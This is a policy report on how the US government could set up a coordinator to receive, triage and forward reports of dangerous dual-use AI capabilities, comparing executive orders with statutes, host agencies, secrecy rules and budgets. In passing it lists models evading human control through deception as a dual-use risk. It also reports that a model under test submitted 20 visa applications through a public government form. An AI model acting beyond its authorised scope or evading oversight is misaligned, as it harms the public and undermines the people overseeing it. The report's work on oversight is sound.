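# Setting up a US government coordinator for reports on dual-use AI capabilities: executive action or legislation

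## What the coordinator would do, and the two ways to create it

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that could seriously harm security or public safety, and may also help people defend against such harm. A typical example is finding unknown software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. The company that builds a model usually discovers such a capability first, during its own testing. The government agencies that would have to deal with the consequences may hear of it much later, or from the news.

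Since 2024, researchers have proposed that one US government office, the coordinator, should receive capability reports, sort them and pass them to the agencies able to respond. A capability report is a report to the government that a model has, or may have, a dual-use capability. The President or an agency could create the coordinator by executive action, which means an executive order, a presidential memorandum or an agency decision that relies on powers the government already holds. Congress could instead create it by statute. The choice affects what the office is allowed to do and how long it is likely to last.

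### What counts as a dual-use capability

Most discussion starts from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Strictly speaking, Biden defined a kind of model. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large, general-purpose model that performs very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. The text of the order in the Federal Register (2023) has three examples of such tasks:

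- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model falls under the definition if it has the dangerous ability, even if its developer has added safeguards meant to keep users from accessing it. Users sometimes get around safeguards, and a thief who copies the model may be able to remove them.

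O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) borrowed this wording for their own proposal in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, but they also reported that many experts find current definitions too vague. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organizations and universities, many of whom raised this problem independently. The paper gives no count but describes the point as one of the firmer areas of agreement. Biden's order does not specify how much easier "substantially" means, or how large a risk must be to count as "serious". O'Brien and colleagues note that even a simple label such as "high" danger could mean ten expected deaths to one reader and a thousand or more to another.

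Vague reporting rules can lead companies to report too much or too little. A company that fears punishment for silence may report everything and overwhelm the office, while others may withhold a report because they cannot tell whether the law protects it. The problem is worst for capabilities such as autonomy, which experts have not agreed how to measure. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a longer list of capabilities, including manipulation and a model's ability to copy itself and keep running. They also wanted explicit thresholds and some recognition of defensive uses. They did not set the thresholds because that would take better methods of testing models and estimating risk. Whoever drafts an order or a statute will have to set them or have an agency do it.

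### The 2024 proposal

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, took their basic idea from coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In this cybersecurity practice, someone who discovers a software flaw tells the maker privately, often through an intermediary, so that a repair is ready before attackers learn of the flaw. The purpose is to give defenders time, which they have only while hostile actors do not know that a capability exists or cannot get a model that has it.

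The proposal starts with "finders", the people who first notice a capability. They may be members of a developer's own testing team, evaluators under contract to the developer, staff of a government testing body, or independent researchers. Anyone outside government who reports a capability is an outside reporter, including an employee who reports against the company's wishes.

The coordinator would collect reports, judge their subject and urgency, and forward the important ones. O'Brien and colleagues would have each report identify the model, give the results of all dual-use testing, describe the developer's precautions and state how much computing power was used for training. Reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which are trade secrets and would be useful to a thief. The staff would need enough technical knowledge to check how a finder has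 labeled a result, because a biological finding labeled as cyber would go to the wrong agency. They would also handle capabilities that no existing agency is responsible for. Companies could still call a contact at the health department directly, since O'Brien and colleagues intend the office as a minimum channel that is always open.

The coordinator would cost an estimated $8 million a year, including $6 million for 15 staff, and would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually. Most of the early reports would come from five to ten companies. These figures are rough because the budget was scaled from one for managing software vulnerabilities, and the number of reports is based on the assumption that each leading company tests its models about once a quarter.

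"Defenders" then act on the reports. The most important are federal agencies, called defender agencies, which each act on reports in their own field, such as health, energy or cybersecurity. AI companies and other private firms can also be defenders. For example, firms that make DNA to order could screen out dangerous sequences. For each type of threat, a lead agency would run a working group of the relevant agencies and companies. The most severe threats would go to the President and the National Security Council, the President's main forum for security matters.

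O'Brien and colleagues designed all this around four gaps that they saw in 2024:

- An evaluation gap: tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, and experts disagreed about which results should cause alarm.
- A reporting gap: companies feared leaks and regulatory trouble, employees and contracted evaluators had no protection against retaliation, and independent researchers had no obvious place to send a finding.
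- A coordination gap: the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security received the test results that developers had to report under Biden's order, but it was in no position to distribute them widely across government.
- A defense gap: agencies had only begun to take charge of AI threats in their fields, and nobody clearly owned problems such as deception by a model.

A coordinator would directly address the reporting and coordination gaps, and the working groups would address the defense gap. The evaluation gap would largely remain. O'Brien and colleagues assumed that tests would improve, and asked Congress to fund more government testing. The coordinator depends on that improvement, because unreliable test results would make its warnings unreliable.

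### A cyber case from discovery to response

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case. A leading AI company is partway through training a model when an evaluation shows a sharp jump in ability. The model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in the computer systems of critical infrastructure without human help. The company has not released it, but a hostile government or criminal group could steal it or build something similar.

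The company reports the finding to the coordinator. The coordinator passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the working group on cyber threats. CISA verifies the evaluation, using testing capacity the government built in advance, and finds the result alarming enough to take to the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and limits its deployment.

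The slower part of the response uses the model for defense. The agencies responsible for particular infrastructure sectors work with the company, using the model to search those sectors for vulnerabilities, which operators then patch. Policymakers also impose security requirements on American developers to make theft harder. A year later, an adversary uses a comparable model to attack US infrastructure but achieves very little, because defenders have already fixed the major vulnerabilities.

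The first case assumes favorable conditions for the defenders. The developer finds the capability before release and reports it willingly, CISA has people who can check the result, and a full year passes before anyone catches up. The second case, about a tool for designing viruses, allows for a less cooperative developer. Academic researchers discover the danger while testing the tool before release. If the law requires the developer to report, the researchers tell the developer, which tells the coordinator. If the law doesn't require it and the developer stays silent, the researchers have to go to the coordinator themselves through a whistleblower channel.

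The premise of the cyber case has since become real. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) with advanced cyber capabilities.

### Orders, rules and statutes

An executive order is a signed instruction from the President to the executive branch. It rests on authority that the Constitution or a statute gives the President, and it binds agencies and their staff. It applies to a private company only where the government already has some legal power over it. For example, Biden created the 2023 reporting duty by telling the Commerce Secretary to require information from developers, citing the Defense Production Act as the legal basis.

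Executive orders also have limits on money and enforcement. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), in June 2026. Its closing provisions, which are usual for such orders, require agencies to carry it out within existing law and as far as appropriations allow, and give nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court.

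The President who signed an executive order, or any later President, can revoke it by signing another. Courts can block an order that exceeds the President's authority, and Congress can override one by statute, although the President may veto the bill. The Congressional Research Service records that Trump rescinded Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Another order started a review of what agencies had done under Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025).

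An agency rule, or regulation, is a binding requirement that an agency issues under a power Congress has given it. The agency must usually publish a draft, invite public comment and explain its final decision. Withdrawing a finished rule normally requires the same steps, which can take a year or more. Courts can set aside a rule that goes beyond the underlying statute or that the agency has failed to justify, and Congress can overturn one by passing a law. An agency can generally reorganize its own offices without a rule, but it is more likely to need one to impose a lasting duty on companies.

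A statute is an act of Congress that the President has signed, or that two-thirds of each chamber have passed over a veto. It can give an agency new powers and change what older statutes require. Only another statute can repeal it, though courts can strike it down if it violates the Constitution, and Congress sometimes includes an expiry date. Even a permanent statute does not guarantee a working office, because Congress can fail to fund the office or an administration can fail to staff it.

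### Which parts of the job need Congress

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that Congress assign the coordinator's role to an office, strengthen developers' duty to report, and give legal protection to those who do. They said either the President or Congress could name the agencies that lead the response. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) divided the work the same way in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter memo from the same month. They asked Congress to fund a coordinating office inside the Bureau of Industry and Security, and added that the President could name the lead agencies without Congress.

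This amounts to a claim that one can test: creating a coordinator takes an act of Congress, and choosing the defender agencies does not.

The reasons given for the claim support only a narrower one. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that the Defense Production Act could support a complex reporting duty with no end date. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that a court or the next administration might end that duty, and within seven months the next administration had rescinded the order that imposed it. Both groups also wanted firmer protection for companies that report. These are good reasons to ask Congress for a reporting duty and legal protections, but they do not show that a President cannot open an office to receive voluntary reports.

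As a fallback, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a coordinator could still offer a standard online form for voluntary reports without a new statute. It could also sign agreements with companies, promising to keep information confidential and use it only for stated purposes. They also consider a coordinator outside government, which might need neither an executive order nor a statute. There is now a partial precedent for acting without Congress, since Trump used Executive Order 14409 to have the Treasury form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

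The claim is too broad to accept or reject as a whole, so it helps to split the coordinator's job into the separate powers that the cyber case relies on.

| Power | What it involves | Where the cyber case relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | An office has the official job of accepting capability reports, with a secure channel and staff who understand them | The developer knows whom to tell |
| Require | The government can oblige developers to report by a deadline and can penalize those who do not | The developer reports even if it would rather wait |
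| Protect | Outside reporters have legal cover against lawsuits, punishment, retaliation and the release of trade secrets | The developer hands over its full test results |
| Share | The coordinator may lawfully pass reports to other agencies and, where useful, to companies | CISA, the National Security Council and the sector agencies all learn of the finding |
| Spend | The government has money for staff, testing and secure systems | CISA can check the developer's result |
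| Last | The office and its legal basis survive a change of President or of priorities | Patching continues for a year |

An office can hold some of these powers and lack others. Under Biden's order, the Bureau of Industry and Security could require reports, but it had little capacity to share them, and the order was later revoked. An office that relied on voluntary reporting could start receiving reports quickly, but it would depend on the goodwill of the companies it most needed to hear from.

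In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December 2026. The executive branch was using the voluntary arrangements of Order 14409 and a separate nonbinding accord with leading developers. That accord gives the companies until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

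## Choosing the agency and moving reports between agencies

Before writing an order or a bill, a drafter must decide which agency will house the coordinator. The host's existing powers determine much of what the office can do on its first day, and its reputation affects how much companies will tell it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested several possible hosts, while Kraprayoon and colleagues chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology.

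Their main reason, that the bureau was already collecting test results under Biden's order, no longer applies because the order has ended. Their other reasons still hold. The bureau's staff know AI and its hardware from running export controls, and they deal regularly with the companies that rent out computing power.

The bureau is also a regulator that can deny export licenses and fine companies. A developer might fear that if it reported a dangerous cyber capability, the bureau would restrict its sales abroad. A use restriction, which bars agencies from using a report to regulate or punish whoever made it, would reduce that fear, but only if companies trusted the bureau to follow it.

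### The candidate agencies

Kraprayoon and colleagues compared the bureau with three alternatives: the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), CISA, and a small Energy Department office for emerging technologies. Executive Order 14409 has since given AI work to the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

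| Agency | Legal mandate | Power over companies | Classified work | Standing with AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Export controls; industry surveys under the Defense Production Act | Can deny licenses and impose fines | Some, for export cases | Knows the industry, but developers may fear enforcement |
| CAISI | No statute of its own | None | Limited; depends on partner agencies | Testing agreements with leading developers |
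| CISA | Statutory hub for sharing cyber threat information | Mostly voluntary programs | Cleared staff; its department can sponsor clearances for company staff | Long record with infrastructure operators, less with AI developers |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons and the national laboratories | Little over AI developers | Its own clearance system and classified test facilities | Research partnerships |
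| Treasury | Finance, plus new duties under Order 14409 | Enforces sanctions and oversees parts of banking | Has an intelligence office | Close to banks, new to AI developers |
| NSA | Signals intelligence and the security of sensitive networks | None over AI developers | Almost all of its work | Respected on cyber; secrecy may deter researchers |

CISA has the strongest legal basis for sharing reports, but only in cybersecurity. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, also has duties in counterterrorism, disaster response and protection against chemical, biological and nuclear attack, which Kraprayoon and colleagues considered a good fit. CISA's own staff would still be poorly equipped to judge a report about a tool for designing biological viruses.

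The Energy Department is strongest on nuclear risks because it contains the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted that agency to lead the response to nuclear reports. They were more cautious about making the department the coordinator because its emerging-technology office was much smaller than the other candidates.

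A June 26 letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) to two White House officials describes the newer roles. Under Order 14409, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The Treasury also has a role through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These agencies are well placed to judge a cyber report. A coordinator built around them would need other experts on biological weapons and models that evade human control, because the agencies' assessments do not cover those fields.

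In October 2026 companies gained one more place to report. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Five days later the Force's leaders told AI companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form.

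The Force's statement mentioned no penalty for failing to report. It also concerned past incidents, whereas a capability report should arrive before anyone has misused the model or lost control of it, which is why Kraprayoon and colleagues focused on capabilities. The Force may also discourage candid reports because one of its co-chairs runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can bring cases against companies.

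None of these bodies combines broad technical knowledge, a firm mandate and developers' trust, but a single office does not need all three. The Commerce Department contains both the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI, so the Commerce Secretary could have the bureau collect any compulsory reports and CAISI assess them. CISA, the Energy Department and the NSA could then act as defender agencies. This arrangement seems to make the best use of existing staff, but it depends heavily on CAISI, which had a difficult 2026.

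### CAISI's legal basis and its position in 2026

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate. The department set up the center in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

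Congress has never established the center by statute. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, lists the center among offices that lack both statutory authorization and adequate funding. The institute wants Congress to provide both, partly to protect the center's mission from political turnover. For now, the center relies on NIST's general powers to study AI measurement and develop voluntary standards. These powers let it test a model with the developer's consent, but not demand a report. A future Commerce Secretary could also reorganize or close the center without needing Congress to repeal a law that names it.

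The center gets access to models through agreements with developers. It signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the 2026 agreements let government evaluators test models before and after their public release. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. No other civilian agency has a comparable relationship with so many leading developers. However, a company that agrees to outside testing has not necessarily agreed to report the results of its own tests.

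In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Senator Budd also referred only to "reports" of such an instruction when he asked the White House to let the center keep working and, where possible, keep publishing.

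The evidence for the instruction therefore comes from anonymous accounts, but its apparent effect is better established. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center had stopped publishing its research by November and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The center may have continued testing, since Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still described it in October as evaluating advanced models and having a role in the administration's testing framework.

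The changes in the center's leadership matter more than a pause in publishing, which would not disqualify it as coordinator because a coordinator keeps most reports confidential anyway. According to ABC News, the center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

Control of the center also appears to be moving toward the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials.

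Supporters of the move expect it to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress its findings. The move could also make a coordinator's job harder, because developers might become as guarded with staff who answer to the White House as they would be with a regulator. Companies might speak freely to NIST because it has no power over them, whereas this administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Congress could address this by passing a law that places the center in NIST and specifies who supervises its director. A President could order the same arrangement, but the next President could undo it.

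### Rules for passing a report on

After the coordinator receives a report, three labeling systems affect who else may see it: classification, controlled unclassified information and the Traffic Light Protocol. The cyber case described earlier would probably involve all three.

A company's report would normally arrive unclassified. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and only if its release could be expected to damage national security. But the Atomic Energy Act restricts data about nuclear weapon design, and the government has long read the act as covering such data whoever produces it. A model's answer about weapon design could therefore fall under nuclear secrecy rules as soon as the model produces it. Any coordinator would need a secure way to send such material to the Energy Department.

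Different rules apply once the government tests the company's model. If the NSA runs its classified benchmark, people generally need a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a work-related reason to see the results. Agencies can usually share classified information with people elsewhere in government who meet these conditions, unless the agency that originated it requires prior permission.

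Sharing outside government is harder. A developer that reports a capability might be unable to see the government's assessment of the model. An electricity company that has to patch its systems may employ nobody with a clearance. The usual remedy is an unclassified version that tells operators what to fix and leaves out the sensitive detail. Agencies need time and trained staff to write one, so the coordinator's duties should include that work from the start.

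Outsiders know little about how this exchange works in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office withheld key documents about the voluntary framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

The label "controlled unclassified information" would suit most capability reports. It covers unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect, such as companies' proprietary information. Recipients don't need a security clearance, and an agency may share the material for any lawful government purpose unless a law or marking sets a narrower limit. For example, one standard marking restricts a document to federal employees, and another to federal employees and contractors.

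A labeled report is still subject to other obligations. Reports collected under Section 705, the part of the Defense Production Act behind the 2023 reporting duty, have their own confidentiality rule, and trade-secret law can also restrict disclosure. A coordinator would have to check these restrictions before forwarding a report, and the check is easier if the order or statute names the agencies entitled to receive it.

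The Traffic Light Protocol is a convention that cybersecurity teams use worldwide. The sender marks a message with a color:

- Red limits it to the individual recipients.
- Amber lets recipients share it within their organization and with clients who need it. "Amber+strict" excludes the clients.
- Green allows sharing within the wider professional community.
- Clear places no limit on sharing.

The protocol is useful for warnings to companies because nobody needs a clearance or legal training to follow it, but it has no legal force of its own. A recipient who ignores the color mainly risks being left out of the next warning, and an agency cannot use the color to refuse a disclosure that the law requires.

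Sending less information also reduces the problem. Kraprayoon and colleagues propose marking each report with its level of sensitivity. The coordinator or the lead agency would withhold the names of the people who ran the tests and the details of the company's emergency plans. In the cyber case, agencies that protect the electricity grid could then receive the test results and the advice on repairs without learning who made the discovery.

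### Working groups that include companies

The working groups in the 2024 proposal may fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 because they include companies and civil society groups. The act generally applies when an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain collective advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. The agency must file a charter, balance the viewpoints represented, announce meetings in advance and normally open them to the public. It can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but it must justify the closure. These steps take time that a working group might not have, and a public notice could reveal that something is wrong.

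Agencies can avoid this in some cases. A group made up entirely of federal employees is exempt, and its members can consult companies one at a time. The act also generally doesn't cover meetings held only to exchange facts or hear individual opinions. That exception would cover a briefing on a new capability, but an agency would have a weaker claim to it once the companies began to agree on joint recommendations.

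The Department of Homeland Security has a clearer option, because Congress has allowed its Secretary to exempt the department's committees from the act. Kraprayoon and colleagues see this as an advantage of choosing CISA, since its working groups could meet in private and would not need a member from every part of the industry. The department used this power in 2006 to create its main council for infrastructure operators. It kept the power when it dissolved the council in March 2025, but companies no longer had that forum.

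Congress has also exempted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from the act when its Director finds that national security makes compliance impossible. This exemption might cover some groups connected with the Super Intelligence Force, depending on who formally sets them up. If the coordinator were in the Commerce Department, a President could not waive the act by executive order, so the department would have to use the narrower exceptions or get an exemption from Congress.

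### Staff, money and the number of reports

The $8 million budget allows $6 million for the 15 staff ($400,000 each), $1.5 million for technology, $300,000 for outreach and $200,000 for training. The total comes to $80,000 per report if the office receives 100 reports a year, and $8,000 if it receives 1,000.

Fifteen people each working about 1,800 hours a year have 27,000 hours in total. If they did nothing else, they could spend 270 hours on each report at 100 reports a year, or 27 hours at 1,000. An expert could read and sort a technical report in 27 hours, but could rarely repeat the tests behind it. The budget covers only sorting and compliance, so the defender agencies or CAISI would have to pay for checking results.

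The proposed budget of $400,000 per person looks sufficient because it is well above a federal salary. According to the America First Policy Institute, the highest salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and total pay with bonuses was capped at $250,600. Fifteen people at the top of the scale would cost about $2.9 million in salaries, leaving about $3.1 million of the $6 million budget for benefits, overheads and contractors.

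Recruitment is the harder problem because median pay for software engineers in the industry is above $500,000, according to the institute. Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend direct-hire authority, which speeds up recruitment but does not raise the pay limits. Without a new statute, the government's personnel office can approve higher pay for some critical posts, and agencies can borrow experts from universities and research centers.

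CAISI gets $10 million a year for all its work, according to ABC News, or about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Without extra funds, a coordinator placed there would use four-fifths of CAISI's budget and leave little for the tests the coordinator depends on. A President can assign CAISI the job, but only Congress can give it a lasting budget increase.

The expected number of reports is less certain. Five to ten companies that each test their models once a quarter would complete 20 to 40 rounds of testing a year. Reaching 100 reports a year would take 2.5 to 5 per round, which is plausible if a company files separately for each model and type of danger. Reaching 1,000 would take 25 to 50 per round, which is plausible only if outside researchers send in many reports or the threshold for reporting is low.

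No coordinator exists yet, so there are no records to check the range against. It still looks reasonable for reports of significant new capabilities, although by late 2026 quarterly testing was probably too low an assumption for the leading developers. The range would be far too low if the office also accepted every incident or every software flaw that a model finds, because one model searching for flaws automatically could produce a year's expected number of reports by itself. An order or statute should therefore call for one report per capability and send individual flaws to Gold Eagle.

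Even with that limit, cautious companies could send too many reports. O'Brien and colleagues note that the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for online child sexual abuse material, has had difficulty managing the reports it receives. Both they and Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend a shared method for ranking AI reports, modeled on the one CISA uses to decide which software vulnerabilities need attention first. If companies ranked their reports before sending them, 15 people would have a better chance of keeping up.

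### A coordinator outside government

Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested MITRE, a nonprofit, or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute as the host if no government office can take the job. Both have experience with federally funded research centers, which do long-term work for agencies under contract. For decades, the Software Engineering Institute has also helped coordinate the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Either organization could pay staff more than the federal scale allows and would have no power to punish a company that reported.

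An outside body would still depend on others for money. MITRE runs the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities under a federal contract, which came within a day of lapsing in April 2025 before CISA extended it. An outside body could also expose rival developers to antitrust claims if it passed information between them. Kraprayoon and colleagues propose a safe harbor, a rule that someone who meets stated conditions cannot be sued or punished for a given act. Congress could enact one, or the Federal Trade Commission could issue a letter promising not to act. The letter would be quicker, but it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

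In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, published by Stanford University in March 2025, Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center designed around the needs of independent researchers. It would receive standardized reports of flaws in AI systems, each identifying the system, describing the flaw and explaining how to reproduce it. The center would pass each report to everyone affected, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The same flaw often appears in several companies' systems, so a researcher who contacts only one company leaves the others exposed.

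The center would eventually publish each report, after a delay that gives companies time to fix the problem. This works for flaws that a developer can fix but is much less suitable for dual-use capabilities, because a published method for getting weapon designs out of a model could remain dangerous for years. Longpre and Appel's center would therefore need a category for reports that stay confidential permanently before it could serve as the coordinator. Its reporting form and wide network of recipients would be useful whichever agency houses the coordinator.

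The role could also go to an industry information-sharing and analysis center, a member organization through which companies in one sector, such as banking, exchange warnings about threats. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. Kraprayoon and colleagues thought this model could handle vulnerabilities in AI systems and information about attackers, but they saw capability reports as a separate task that needs its own process. Because its members run it, such a center is also a poor place for an employee to report against a member company's wishes.

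Some researchers might trust a private coordinator more than a federal office. But a private coordinator could not order an agency to respond, and it could receive classified results only if the government cleared its staff and facilities. Federal agencies would still have to name an office to take its reports and decide who acts on them.

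## Creating the office by executive order

A President can create the coordinator without creating a new agency. The order would assign the job to an agency with suitable legal powers and direct other agencies to cooperate with it. Executive Order 14409 fills three pages of the Federal Register, and an order for a coordinator need not be longer. Most of the legal limits concern what the office may ask of outsiders and how it may spend money.

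### From statute to reporting channel

An executive order can only direct powers that already exist, so the drafter starts with a statute. In the Commerce Department, CAISI could assess capability reports under NIST's power to study AI measurement. Forwarding a report to the Energy Department is harder to describe as measurement, so the order should give that task to the Commerce Secretary, who can assign it within the department. Unless a law restricts it, agencies can generally share unclassified information with each other without a special statute. Where Congress has given a power to a named official, the order should tell that official to use it, as Biden did in 2023.

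The President could create the office by executive order or by memorandum. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, an overview for Congress, finds no clear difference in substance between the two. The government does not have to publish an order that affects only federal agencies and their staff, so a President could set up the coordinator in an unpublished memorandum. That might suit a classified channel between agencies, but people outside government would not know where to send a report.

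Drafts usually go through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, which collects comments from the agencies affected. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then checks that the order is lawful. Presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence, but the steps give the agencies that must cooperate a chance to object before the President signs.

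Naming those agencies is the main reason to involve the President. The Commerce Secretary could open a reporting office by departmental decision but could not make CISA or the NSA act on the reports it forwards. In Order 14409, Trump gave most tasks one lead agency and a list of agencies to consult. An order for a coordinator should do the same, and should also require each defender agency to name a contact and acknowledge urgent reports within a fixed time.

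The last steps are to open the reporting channel and set deadlines. Trump allowed 30 days for the software clearinghouse and 60 days for a voluntary framework on frontier models. Officials answer to the President for such deadlines, and outsiders have no remedy if officials miss one. Thirty days is enough to appoint staff and publish an address for reports, but rarely enough to issue a standard form, because of the paperwork rules described below.

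### Presidential power with and without Congress

Courts judge disputed presidential actions by a framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. President Truman had ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court struck down the order. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that sorted presidential actions into three categories. Later courts have followed his opinion more closely than the majority's.

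A President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. One example is asking CAISI to evaluate a model with the developer's consent. The drafter can strengthen the order by citing the statute that authorizes each task. Trump cited no particular statute at the start of Order 14409. This omission matters little for voluntary work but would weaken an order that imposed duties on companies.

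Jackson described a "zone of twilight" in which the President may be able to act alone because Congress has neither granted nor denied a power. A coordinator for every kind of dual-use capability probably falls partly in this zone, since no statute mentions one. The legal risk is small as long as reporting stays voluntary, because few people would have the kind of injury they need to bring a lawsuit. Long practice can also support the President's claim to a power. Richards recounts that in 1915 the Court upheld a presidential power to set aside public land, partly because Congress had let at least 252 earlier orders stand.

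The President's power is weakest when he acts against what Congress wants. Truman's order seizing the steel mills was such a case because Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes. The majority also noted that Congress had considered seizure in 1947 and rejected it. In 2018 a federal appeals court applied the same framework to Trump's order withholding grants from "sanctuary" cities, and ruled against it because Congress had not authorized the condition. A President who threatened to withhold research grants from universities that failed to file capability reports would face the same objection.

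The frontier AI bills now before Congress do not put a coordinator in this weakest category, because a bill that has not passed is not a refusal. If Congress voted down a reporting duty or passed a law making reports voluntary, a later order imposing that duty would look much more like the steel seizure.

Congress can also approve an order after the fact. President Harding created an oil reserve in Alaska in 1923 but may have lacked the power to include land under water. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress had fixed any lack of authority when it recognized the reserve in the law making Alaska a state. The Court has also treated spending acts that referred to an earlier order as approval of that order. A spending act that funded the coordinator by name would therefore also strengthen the office's legal basis.

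### Putting standard questions to ten or more people

The standard online form that O'Brien and colleagues suggested as a fallback would come under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Act requires an agency to get OMB's approval before it asks ten or more people or organizations outside the federal government identical questions. This applies to voluntary questions and also to questions that an executive order requires, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's short guide *Does the Paperwork Reduction Act apply to collections*.

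A coordinator would find it difficult to stay under the limit even if it expected to hear from only five to ten companies. Under the detailed rules in eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), the count runs over twelve months and includes separately incorporated affiliates, and a request to all or most of an industry is presumed to reach ten. An agency could try to show that fewer than ten companies build frontier models, but that argument would fail if the form were also open to independent researchers.

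Ordinary approval takes at least about 90 days and normally no more than about 120, plus the time the agency spends drafting the form and considering comments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024), the agency publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days, then submits the form to OMB, which has another 60 days to decide. A second comment period of 30 days runs during OMB's review. Approval lasts up to three years.

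OMB can approve a form faster in an emergency. The agency must show that it needs the information sooner, that the information is essential to its mission, and that the normal process will not work. It can meet the last condition by pointing to likely public harm, an unexpected event, or a deadline set by statute or a court. An executive order demanding a form in 30 days would not meet that condition by itself. The Commerce Department would have to argue that waiting could harm the public, which is plausible for a model that can attack critical infrastructure.

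Emergency approval lasts no more than 90 days. The agency should start the ordinary process on the same day, and could still face a month without approval if OMB took all the time it is allowed. If OMB misses its deadline, the agency can demand a temporary approval of up to a year.

An agency needs no approval to publish a general invitation for comments, question a single company, or ask unstandardized follow-up questions. The coordinator could therefore start by publishing an address and an open invitation to report, and add the form later. Early reports would be harder to compare, because each reporter would decide what to include. Hiring MITRE to run the form would not avoid the approval process, because the rules treat an agency as the sponsor of any information collection it contracts out.

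The act also exempts intelligence activities and some work on securing communications. This gives a President who wants speed a weak reason to make the NSA or the Director of National Intelligence the host. The exemption depends on the activity and not just the agency, and collecting biological test results from American companies may not qualify.

Two other paperwork rules affect the form. OMB will not normally approve a request that companies answer in less than 30 days, or report more often than quarterly, unless the agency shows a substantial need. Urgent capability reports should meet that test. OMB also will not approve a form that promises confidentiality without support in a statute or regulation, unless a statute or some other substantial need requires it. This rule is harder to satisfy because the executive order alone would not provide that support.

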